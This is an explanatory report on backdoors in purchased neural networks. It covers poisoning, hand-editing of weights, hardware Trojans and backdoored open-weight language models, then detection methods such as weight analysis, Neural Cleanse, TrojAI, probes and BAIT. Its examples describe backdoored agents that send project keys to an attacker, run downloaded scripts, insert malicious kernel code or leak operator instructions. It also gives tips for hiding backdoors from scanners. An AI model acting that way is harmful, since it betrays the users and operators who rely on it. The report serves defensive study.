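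*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks. In its example, a company is building a door lock that opens when it recognises an employee's face, and it buys the face-recognition network as an IP core. A malicious vendor has trained the network to accept a spy's face as well. The company never finds out because it has no reason to test the system with photographs of the spy.

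The idea of a backdoor came partly from a way of protecting intellectual property. Some trainers put a watermark in a network so that they can later prove they made it. Liu and colleagues describe the watermark as a set of inputs with answers the trainer chose in advance. A backdoor works in much the same way, so even an honest seller may have a reason to build in responses that customers don't know about.

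Liu and colleagues compare such a network to a chip with a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit. Both work correctly except under rare conditions, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose either. But the comparison is inaccurate in two ways.

People expect a neural network to make mistakes, which makes a backdoor harder to notice. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible input pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all, and one wrong sum proves that something is broken. By contrast, a street-sign classifier with 98% accuracy gets 100 out of 5,000 validation photographs wrong, and the customer has already agreed to accept that. If one of those errors comes from a backdoor, it looks like the other 99. The customer also can't try every input, because the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has more than 7,000 digits.

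The other difference is that the customer has nothing to compare the network with. Chip engineers can sometimes use a "golden" chip, one they know is clean. For example, they might measure the power consumption and timing of a few chips from a batch, then take those chips apart to confirm that they match the design. If the chips match, the measurements become the standard for the rest of the batch. To get a golden neural network, the customer would have to train one itself, which is the expense it wanted to avoid, and two honest training runs produce different weights anyway.

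The contrast with hardware is slightly overstated, because a golden chip helps mainly when the buyer trusts the design and suspects the factory. If the vendor of an IP core put the Trojan in the design, every chip made from it has the same flaw, so the chip buyer has no clean copy to compare against either. Even then, the chip buyer is better off than the model buyer, because a written specification defines the right output for each input. The closest thing a street-sign classifier has to a specification is a set of labelled photographs, which covers almost none of what the camera will see.

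### What open weights leave out

A customer who downloads an open-weight model can inspect the weights, but they contain no readable record of which examples produced them. *Open-weight* is therefore a weaker term than *open-source*, which for ordinary software means that anyone can read the code and build the program from it. A fully open release comes closer to open-source because it includes the training data, the training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

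| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Secret | Public | Public |
| Training data | Secret | Usually secret | Public |
| Training code | Secret | Often secret or incomplete | Public |
| Checkpoints | Secret | Rarely public | Usually public |
| What a customer can do | Ask the model questions | Also read, test and change the weights | Also search the data and repeat parts of the training |

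Companies that publish open weights differ greatly in how much else they reveal. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 in Wan and colleagues' index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

A publisher that releases its model's weights may still have reason to keep the training process secret. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, releasing the full training data would document the breach of Anthropic's terms. People who use models built on Kimi, such as Harvey's Tenet, can't check whether this happened.

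### What full openness adds and costs

Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, are fully open models. A customer can search the training data of such a model for the questions in its acceptance test. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed this kind of overlap. An investigator can also compare checkpoints. If a strange behaviour is missing from one and present in the next, the investigator can concentrate on the data the trainer used in between.

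The customer can also check the training by repeating some of it. If Olmo 3's developers had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints during the $2.75 million main run, repeating the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints would cost about $27,500. A large company could afford that, but if a trainer had tampered with only one stretch, checking one stretch at random would miss it 99 times out of 100. The customer would also have to decide how much of any difference in the weights was due to rounding.

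Unless someone repeats the training run, the customer still has to trust the publisher. A dishonest publisher could release clean data and code alongside weights that it trained on something else. Even if the published data is genuine, somebody has to find any problem in it. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would be very hard to spot among trillions of tokens unless the investigator already knew what to look for.

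Storage is a small part of the burden of openness. At two bytes per weight, 100 copies of a model with 32 billion weights take up 6.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The restrictions on data are a much larger burden. The developer has to leave out anything it may use but not republish, remove personal information, and accept that authors and their lawyers can search whatever remains. It also reveals its training recipe to every competitor.

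### Is the secrecy necessary?

xAI argues that companies are unlikely to invest in new products if they can't protect the methods behind them. Olmo 3 and Apertus prove that a developer can publish its whole training process and still produce a useful model. They don't refute xAI, because a non-profit and a group of public institutions don't need to earn back their costs from customers. Their models also cost far less to train than frontier ones.

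IBM is a better test, since it is a business and scored 95 out of 100, the index's highest score ever. The next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. But business customers may simply ask more questions. IBM also had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it isn't competing to have the most capable model. And a high score means a company has described its training well, which is easier than publishing all the data. IBM's example makes it hard to defend how little xAI and Midjourney disclose (both scored 14), but it doesn't show that a frontier developer could publish everything without hurting its business.

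A seller can also show its training to selected people while keeping it secret from rivals. To support its claim to trade secrets, xAI points out that courts have issued protective orders for AI training data. Such an order typically lets the other side's lawyers and experts examine the material but forbids them to pass it on. A seller could offer a customer's auditor access on the same terms. A bank or a defence ministry could pay for that auditor, but a travel company that spends $8,800 on fine-tuning would have to rely on an audit that the seller or a larger customer had paid for.

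## What can a malicious trainer build into a model?

A trainer that nobody audits can teach a model a second, hidden task alongside the one the customer ordered. Much of the early evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who acted as the dishonest trainer in a 2017 study. They used a fixed architecture, as a customer would require, and tested the models on images they had left out of training. They started with handwritten digits because a backdoor there would do little harm and they could try many variations. They then moved to street signs.

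### Handwritten digits

The digit classifier was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. An honestly trained version classified 99.5% of them correctly. The researchers used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is dark in every original image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

Each attack aimed to make a network misread one digit as another whenever the bright pixel was present, such as reading a 1 as a 5. The researchers tried all 90 possible attacks, nine wrong answers for each of the ten digits. They used data poisoning: they copied some of the training images, added the bright pixel and a false label to the copies, and trained on the enlarged set.

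All 90 attacks worked. On ordinary digits, the worst backdoored network had an error rate 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, or 17 extra mistakes in 10,000 images. Some backdoored networks were slightly more accurate than the honestly trained one. On images with the bright pixel, the backdoor failed at most 0.09% of the time.

Gu and colleagues also tried a larger hidden task, in which the network had to label each digit correctly when the trigger was absent and as the next digit up when it was present. The network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images and still classified ordinary images as accurately as the honestly trained network did.

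In some of the attacks, training on the poisoned data failed to settle on good weights until the researchers changed the size of the weight updates or the number of images in each batch. Only the person running the training can make these changes. Poisoning a larger share of the images made the backdoor more reliable but increased the errors on ordinary digits. Poisoning 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

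### Street signs

The sign classifier was closer to something a carmaker might use. It learned from 8,612 photographs of American roads to find each sign and label it as a stop sign, a speed limit or a warning. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The researchers added them to the photographs by computer and, for each sticker, trained a network to label a stop sign bearing it as a speed limit.

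| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | not measured | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe all three backdoored networks as comparable to the honest network on ordinary signs. This overstates the accuracy of the bomb network, which was 2.9 points lower on average and 12 points lower on speed limit signs. A customer who required 88% average accuracy would have rejected only the bomb network. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have questioned all three. But a dishonest trainer can run the same checks on its own images before delivery, and then send the flower network.

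In another version of the attack, the yellow square made the network give a random wrong label to any kind of sign. This network labeled only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The honestly trained network labeled 82.0% of them correctly, so the sticker lowered its accuracy only a little.

The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on digitally added stickers can respond to a real one. One photograph can't show how often that would happen from a moving car, at night or in the rain.

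The backdoor also kept some of its effect after the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs.

### How one network can do two jobs

The customer's architecture fixes how many neurons a network has and how they connect, but not what each neuron detects. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, so what it detects depends on the weights. The digit network had about 280,000 weights, and detecting one bright pixel takes very few of them.

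A simplified example shows why the second job need not disturb the first. Let $p$ be the brightness of the corner pixel, from 0 for dark to 1 for bright, and suppose that one neuron computes

$$h = \max(0,\; p - 0.5)$$

The network gives each digit a score and picks the highest. Suppose the weights leading out of this neuron add a large multiple of $h$ to the score for 5:

$$s_5' = s_5 + 100h$$

In every ordinary image $p = 0$, so $h = 0$ and the scores don't change. When the pixel is bright, $h = 0.5$ and the score for 5 rises by 50. If ordinary scores run to 10 or 20, the network always classifies such an image as a 5. An honestly trained network with the same architecture has the same neuron and connections, but with different numbers in them.

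Training rarely produces anything this neat. Gu and colleagues found small filters in the first layer of the digit networks that responded to the trigger, but they found no such filters in the sign networks, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. In the sign networks, three groups of neurons near the end of the network became active only when a sticker was present.

Networks also tend to have spare capacity. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) switched off the filters of an image classifier one at a time. For about 90% of the filters, accuracy fell by less than 5%. The researchers also built the logical operations "and", "or" and "not" out of single neurons. Any fixed rule about an image breaks down into these operations, so an attacker with enough spare neurons could in principle hide any such rule.

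### What full control adds

Someone who slips bad examples into another company's data has to keep them few enough to escape notice. But a malicious trainer can poison as much of the data as it likes, although the digit experiments show that poisoning more doesn't always work better. It can also attack the model without poisoning the data at all.

One is to change the goal of training. Instead of minimising only the errors on correctly labelled examples, a dishonest trainer can minimise a longer sum:

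$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} + \mu\, D$$

The first term counts errors on ordinary inputs, and the second counts triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails. $D$ measures how far the model's answers to ordinary inputs have drifted from an honest model's. The trainer picks $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to set how much each goal matters. With a term like $D$, the same process that improves the backdoor also works on hiding it.

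An attacker can train a backdoor to stay inactive until the customer adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, one such attack on image models. In one test of the model as delivered, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean model. After the customer adapted the model with prompt learning, a method that takes little compute, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. The attacker must guess roughly what the customer will use the model for. After one bad guess, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its intended task, which any customer would notice.

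Sometimes the attacker only has to supply the training program. Hong and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which altered training code planted a backdoor even though the data was clean. Companies that rent machines and guard their own data are still exposed to this attack if they run a training program somebody else wrote. A finished model can also come with malicious code. Pickle, a format often used for model files, can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file, according to F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security. Such code is ordinary malware, and it works even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights.

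The trainer also chooses the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. For some simple networks, choosing these numbers dishonestly is enough to plant a backdoor.

### Editing the weights by hand

A trainer can also insert a backdoor by editing a finished model's weights directly, without malicious training. Hong and colleagues did this to classifiers of digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. These figures exclude some combinations of network and trigger, either because the trigger was unsuitable or because neither hand-editing nor poisoning worked.

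The researchers planted backdoors by hand-editing networks, which took from a few minutes to an hour and required 50 to 250 sample images but no training data. When they used poisoning on two of the networks instead, they needed at least 1,000 examples to do as well.

All of these models classified images. In November 2026, Microsoft published Lazarus, a similar attack on a language model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the attack needs no retraining and that changing fewer than ten rarely used neurons was enough. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test that changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Running as an agent, the model spent three turns repairing a server as asked. After an ordinary error message appeared, it downloaded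 and ran an external script. This single run shows that the attack is possible but doesn't establish a success rate.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind Lazarus, asked Anthropic's Claude whether anyone could plant a backdoor without retraining, and he credits Claude with working out much of the technique. An attacker may therefore need less expertise than Hong and colleagues had in 2022. Someone other than the trainer could also do this if they can overwrite the stored weights, such as an intruder in the company's file storage. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

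### Tampering with the chip

An attacker can make a network give wrong answers without changing its weights, by tampering with the chip it runs on. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker in the factory or design house that turns a trained network into a circuit. This attacker knows the architecture and the weights but has none of the training or test data. The attacker alters the circuits for a few neurons so that the network gets one particular image wrong.

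The researchers tested this attack on seven-layer networks that classify images of digits and everyday objects. In the fifth layer of the digit network, changing 0.39% of the neurons, about 23 of them, produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. When any wrong answer would do, changing 0.03%, or about two neurons, was enough. (The paper's abstract gives the 0.03% figure for the chosen-answer attack, which doesn't match its results.) Predictions on the test images didn't change. But the researchers only sketched the circuits an attacker might use, and each attack worked on a single preselected image, which makes it much less useful than a sticker that works on any stop sign.

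In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues got around this limit by splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip. They changed the weights so that at most three neurons gave unusually high values when the trigger was present. A small circuit on the chip detected those values, and another then forced the wrong answer. In tests on digits, German traffic signs and everyday objects, the attack worked on every triggered image. The extra circuits added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that the altered model got less than 1% of triggered images wrong when it ran without the malicious chip.

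Amgain and colleagues studied custom chips for small devices, not the general-purpose GPUs that run most large models. A cloud service that only sends back weights couldn't carry out this attack on its own. The attacker could be a supplier that sells the driver-assistance company a complete camera unit with the classifier already on a chip, or a chip maker that receives a clean classifier from the company and alters it before putting it on the chip.

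### Open-weight language models

Anyone can now become a malicious trainer by downloading an open-weight language model, altering it and publishing the result. Several security researchers have shown that this is cheap.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let attackers run their own commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to corrupt. This account comes from Digital Trends, which doesn't name the model, give a success rate or mention a trigger. If there was no trigger, the model would write unsafe code for everybody, and a customer would be more likely to notice.

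In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, which describes a backdoor its researchers built into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 7.6 billion weights. They started with the public weights and used a rented GPU to fine-tune the model on 625 examples, of which 125 were poisoned. The final run cost about $8. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model behaved normally until a certain phrase appeared, then sent the project's passwords and keys to a server the researchers controlled.

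The backdoor worked on 50 out of 50 triggered requests, and the model chose the right action on 50 out of 50 ordinary ones. With so few trials, a backdoor with a true success rate of 98% would get a perfect score more than a third of the time. The ordinary requests tested only whether the model picked the right tool, which is a small part of what a coding assistant does.

A rare phrase is an awkward trigger because somebody has to get it in front of the model. The security company AISLE avoided this by using the task itself as the trigger, so victims would activate the backdoor themselves during their normal work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports on five open-weight models that inserted potentially malicious code every time they were asked to change files in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models behaved normally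 on every other task its researcher tried.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked in *BadEngram* whether an attacker could confine a backdoor to a small part of a very large model. Some newer models have a built-in memory, a huge table of learned numbers that they look up based on the words in the input. A much smaller set of weights controls how these numbers feed into the rest of the calculation. The researchers changed only this smaller set in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion weights (0.019%).

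In this case, the trigger turned off the model's refusals. The researchers wrapped harmful requests in wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, and counted how often the model gave real help. On one set of 115 requests, the altered model helped with 55 when the trigger was present and one when it was absent. The original model helped with four when the trigger was present. The researchers trained a separate copy for another set of 50 requests, and it helped with 32 with the trigger and none without it. The altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

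Fogel and colleagues tested only one large model with this kind of memory already built in. Their best evidence for how the attack works comes from a tiny model with 14.2 million weights. In that model, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs, but on at most 0.32% when they shut off the memory's influence at the trigger. They didn't repeat that experiment on the large model. An attacker who can ask again could still use a backdoor that works about half the time. Someone who only wanted harmful answers could remove the refusals from a private copy, so this backdoor mainly threatens companies that offer the model to the public.

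### Does control of training matter if a little poison is enough?

Paxton-Fear and ProjectDiscovery could have changed anything in their models, but both relied on poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues, in a joint study for Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, needed only 250 poisoned documents and no control over the rest of training. A customer might therefore wonder whether a dishonest trainer is any worse than an outsider who can only poison the data.

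Training data alone can produce quite elaborate backdoors. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, which was developed by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. An attacker who added as few as 90 examples to the fine-tuning data could make a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions once the input was long enough. In another test, the model tried to email the whole conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials when the conversation was longer than 700 tokens.

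So an attacker often doesn't need to control training to plant a backdoor. But the backdoor Souly and colleagues tested only made models produce gibberish, and they measured success by comparing how random the text was with and without the trigger. Anthropic notes that many other backdoors, such as ones that make a model write vulnerable code, can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning for that task. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a model steal passwords.

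The attack by Hu and colleagues on command-typing agents is a closer comparison. Their attacker had no control over the later stages of training and succeeded on only 10.5% of inputs when the trigger was an odd string of characters. ProjectDiscovery also used an unusual phrase as the trigger and succeeded 50 times out of 50. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare these rates fairly, but ProjectDiscovery had the clear advantage of controlling the last stage of training.

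A trainer can also measure how well the backdoor works and try again. When ProjectDiscovery poisoned 15 out of 1,500 examples for a smaller model, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 75% to 98% over three runs that differed only by chance. A malicious trainer would deliver the 98% version, while someone who had only planted those 15 examples in another company's data would have to accept whatever that company's run produced, probably without ever learning the result.

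Later training can also weaken or remove a backdoor planted by an outsider. Souly and colleagues found that training on 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made their backdoor much weaker, and that 2,000 nearly removed it. An honest developer who didn't know the trigger would find such examples harder to write, but its models still go through a lot of further training. A dishonest trainer can plant the backdoor after that training, so the training can't weaken it.

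A trainer who edits the weights by hand also leaves no evidence in the data or the code for an auditor to find, whereas an attacker who poisons the dataset leaves documents there that an investigator might eventually find.

An outsider can post poisoned text anonymously and may reach every developer that collects it, while a hired trainer is named in a contract. Outsiders are therefore probably the more common threat to a company that hires a well-known trainer, even though the trainer could do more damage.

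An attacker who alters an open-weight model can be anonymous and still have full control over it. ProjectDiscovery had all of a trainer's control over its own copy of Qwen for about $8. A real attacker would still have to persuade people to use the altered copy, but people already download altered weights without checking what is in them. According to ProjectDiscovery, the most popular reason is to get an "abliterated" model, which no longer refuses requests.

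## Can the customer find a backdoor by testing the finished model?

A customer who does check a model will probably start by running it on a large number of ordinary inputs. This almost never finds a backdoor, because the trigger is too rare. Suppose the trigger appears in a share $p$ of inputs and the customer runs $N$ random tests. Each test misses the trigger with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one test includes it is

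$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If one input in a billion contains the trigger, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. For a 50% chance, the customer would need about 693 million tests. Someone would still have to notice one strange answer among the model's ordinary mistakes.

An attacker can easily choose a much rarer trigger. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many language models exceed, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens, so no test set will contain the right one by luck. A developer is more likely to encounter a trigger that comes up in normal work, such as AISLE's Linux kernel tasks, but would still have to spot the flaw in the code.

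Researchers have therefore tried to examine the model itself, mostly in one of two ways. In weight analysis, they look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. In trigger inversion, they run the model many times to search for a change to the input that forces one particular output. Both methods usually need white-box access, so they are of little use to a customer who can only send questions to a closed model.

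### Looking for oddities in the weights

Installing a backdoor changes the model's weights, sometimes in a visible pattern. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label, and each row adds up the evidence for its label. If a sticker has to make the classifier label every kind of sign as a speed limit sign, the speed limit row must respond to a much wider range of inputs than the other rows. Reese and colleagues describe a test, developed at the University of California San Diego, that adds up the weights in each row and checks whether one total is unusually high.

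Most backdoors leave fainter patterns, so researchers usually train a second program, a detector, to recognise them. They collect many models of a similar design, some clean and some with planted backdoors. For each layer of each model, they calculate summary figures, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They also calculate singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The detector learns which combinations of these figures are typical of backdoored models and uses them to score new models.

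The standard measure of a detector is its ROC-AUC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve. The curve plots the share of backdoored models the detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the detector ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, for a ROC-AUC of 0.89.

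One difficulty is that neurons have no natural order. Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, and a detector that compares weights position by position will treat them as unrelated. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps a lot, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of German traffic sign classifiers.

Backdoors are harder to detect in large models, which have so many spare weights that a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread across many of them. The detector also needs a reference collection of comparable models, which few customers could afford to train. Detection is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, because the customer can subtract the original weights and study only the difference. But the difference won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the public model.

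### Searching for the trigger

Unlike weight analysis, which estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor, trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known example is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, which relies on a backdoor being a shortcut to the wrong label. Making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the image, but in a backdoored network the trigger can be as small as a sticker.

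For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to a set of clean photographs $x_i$:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\,x_i+m\,\delta),\;t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The patch has colours $\delta$, and the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the patch covers, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The first term is small when the model gives the patched photographs the label $t$. The second grows with the area covered, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The search starts with a random patch and improves it in small steps, much as training improves a model's weights.

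Suppose a sign classifier has ten labels, and the smallest patches cover 55, 58, 59, 61, 63, 65, 66, 70 and 72 pixels for nine of them but only 12 for "speed limit". The median is 62, and the median distance from it is 4. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 gives about 5.9, an estimate of the standard deviation that one extreme value can't distort. Jia and colleagues explain that the method flags any label more than two of these standard deviations from the median. The range here is roughly 50 to 74 pixels, so only "speed limit" is suspicious. The customer can then put the 12-pixel patch on more photographs to see whether it works.

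Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and that few labels are backdoored. An attacker can violate the first assumption by slightly warping the whole image instead of adding a patch. Jia and colleagues found that a dishonest trainer could also evade it just by lowering the learning rate while training on the poisoned examples.

Trigger inversion can also be slow, because it needs a separate search for every possible target. For models that find several objects in one picture, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but one set of government tests allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

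Text causes a different problem because a search can adjust a pixel slightly, but not a word. The same team's PICCOLO method gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the probabilities gradually until a few words stand out. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these words, so it can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

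### The TrojAI tests

Developers of scanners can easily fool themselves by testing on backdoors they built. The US intelligence research agency IARPA tried to prevent this in its TrojAI programme, described in Reese and colleagues' final report. Starting in 2020, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme and planted backdoors in about half. Research teams received some of these models and were told which had backdoors. They then sent their detectors to NIST, which tested them on models the teams hadn't seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

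NIST first ranked the detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence scores, which had little to do with finding backdoors, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC. That made the rankings fairer, but a customer with a single model must also decide what score counts as an alarm, and ROC-AUC doesn't provide that threshold.

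Trigger inversion was probably more successful than weight analysis. In eleven rounds on images and text, the Purdue team's methods scored between 0.90 and 0.96. Weight analysis was much faster and sometimes just as good, with one team's version scoring 0.99 on two sets of malware detectors. But it scored only 0.75 on models that find objects in pictures, where trigger inversion scored 0.93. Neither worked well on models that recognise malware from its network traffic (0.72 and 0.71).

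The teams had to rework their methods considerably for each new kind of model. Even within one kind, many detectors were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. This is a problem for customers because a dishonest trainer chooses those details and can lie about them.

The results on language models are the hardest to interpret. In a round that began in April 2024, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The hidden set had only 12 models, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If half had backdoors, a detector that guessed at random would rank all six above the six clean models about once in 924 tries.

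Researchers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the official round. The backdoor triggers in these models all worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept a less reliable backdoor for a better chance of escaping detection.

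Weak backdoors don't always escape detection, though. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well when the backdoors were much less reliable, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of under 0.05. The later comparison included only 12 models, so it's hard to know which result is more typical.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and too expensive to run. The April 2024 backdoors were simple, each linking a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the largest models in the programme had 9 billion weights. Many current models are far larger, and their owners worry about more complicated behaviour, such as writing code with subtle flaws.

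### Probes that learn from the trigger

One TrojAI experiment used a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to look for texts that set off a backdoor. The probe works on activations, the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it reads a text. The researchers averaged the activations for texts that set off the backdoor and for texts that didn't, then calculated the difference between the two averages. They could then score any new text by how far its activations lay in the direction of that difference.

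Probes trained for the backdoors in 40 models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, with the best layer chosen for each backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's response had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

These probes don't solve the customer's problem, because the researchers trained them on examples containing the known trigger. A customer who had such examples would already know about the backdoor. The scores also measure how well a probe picks out triggered texts, not how well it tells a backdoored model from a clean one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Its method separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but here too the researchers already knew the triggers. The paper is more useful for understanding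 how a backdoor operates than for finding one.

Some probes can be trained without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions earlier probes that were trained on generic pairs of prompts and still scored above 0.99 on models with deliberately planted backdoors. But such a probe can react only when the model receives a triggered input, so it might serve as an alarm for a model already in use, but not as an acceptance test.

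*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes another alarm of this kind. It compares a model's answers with a safe baseline and regularly tests the model on questions with known answers. The reported accuracy was 92.5%, with no false alarms. An alarm during use could limit the damage from an agent about to leak passwords, if it can stop the agent in time.

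### Natural Trojans and false alarms

Scanners also find backdoors that nobody planted. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural Trojans. One image classifier with no planted backdoor performed significantly differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8:00 and 9:00 a.m. An attacker who found such a shortcut could exploit it much like a planted trigger.

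Natural Trojans caused many of the false alarms in TrojAI. In clean object-detection models, a search can find patches that fool the model more than half the time. When the Purdue team searched for real triggers in backdoored models, the patches they recovered often had success rates of only 50–70%. A patch that works 60% of the time could therefore come from a clean model or a backdoored one.

The Ex-Ray method tries to tell planted triggers from natural ones by looking at which features a candidate trigger uses. If those features are mostly the ones that normally distinguish the two classes, such as the different noses of two people, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A serious natural Trojan isn't evidence that the trainer cheated, though a customer may still want to reject the model.

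False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If customers scan 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner catches 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx 1.9\%$$

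In a test set like TrojAI's, where half the models have backdoors, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be real.

Running a second scanner on every flagged model would help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 27% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. The improvement would probably be smaller, since a natural Trojan that sets off one scanner may well set off another. Trigger inversion has the advantage of giving the customer a candidate trigger to test. Weight analysis gives only a number, which is a weak reason to throw away an expensive model or try to train the backdoor out of it.

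Passing the scan lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, because only 5 of the 94,910 models that pass have one. But this assumes that the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors attackers actually use. Attackers will prefer kinds that it misses, and cryptographers have proved that some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient test would find.

### Newer scanners for language models

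BAIT, which the Purdue team used to win TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns strong links between the words in that sentence, so when given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts. If one starting token leads to the same continuation across the prompts with very high probability, BAIT flags the model.

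In the team's tests on 125 models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Three of the models were closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's online service, so BAIT doesn't always need the weights. However, it works only if the attacker's output is a fixed text.

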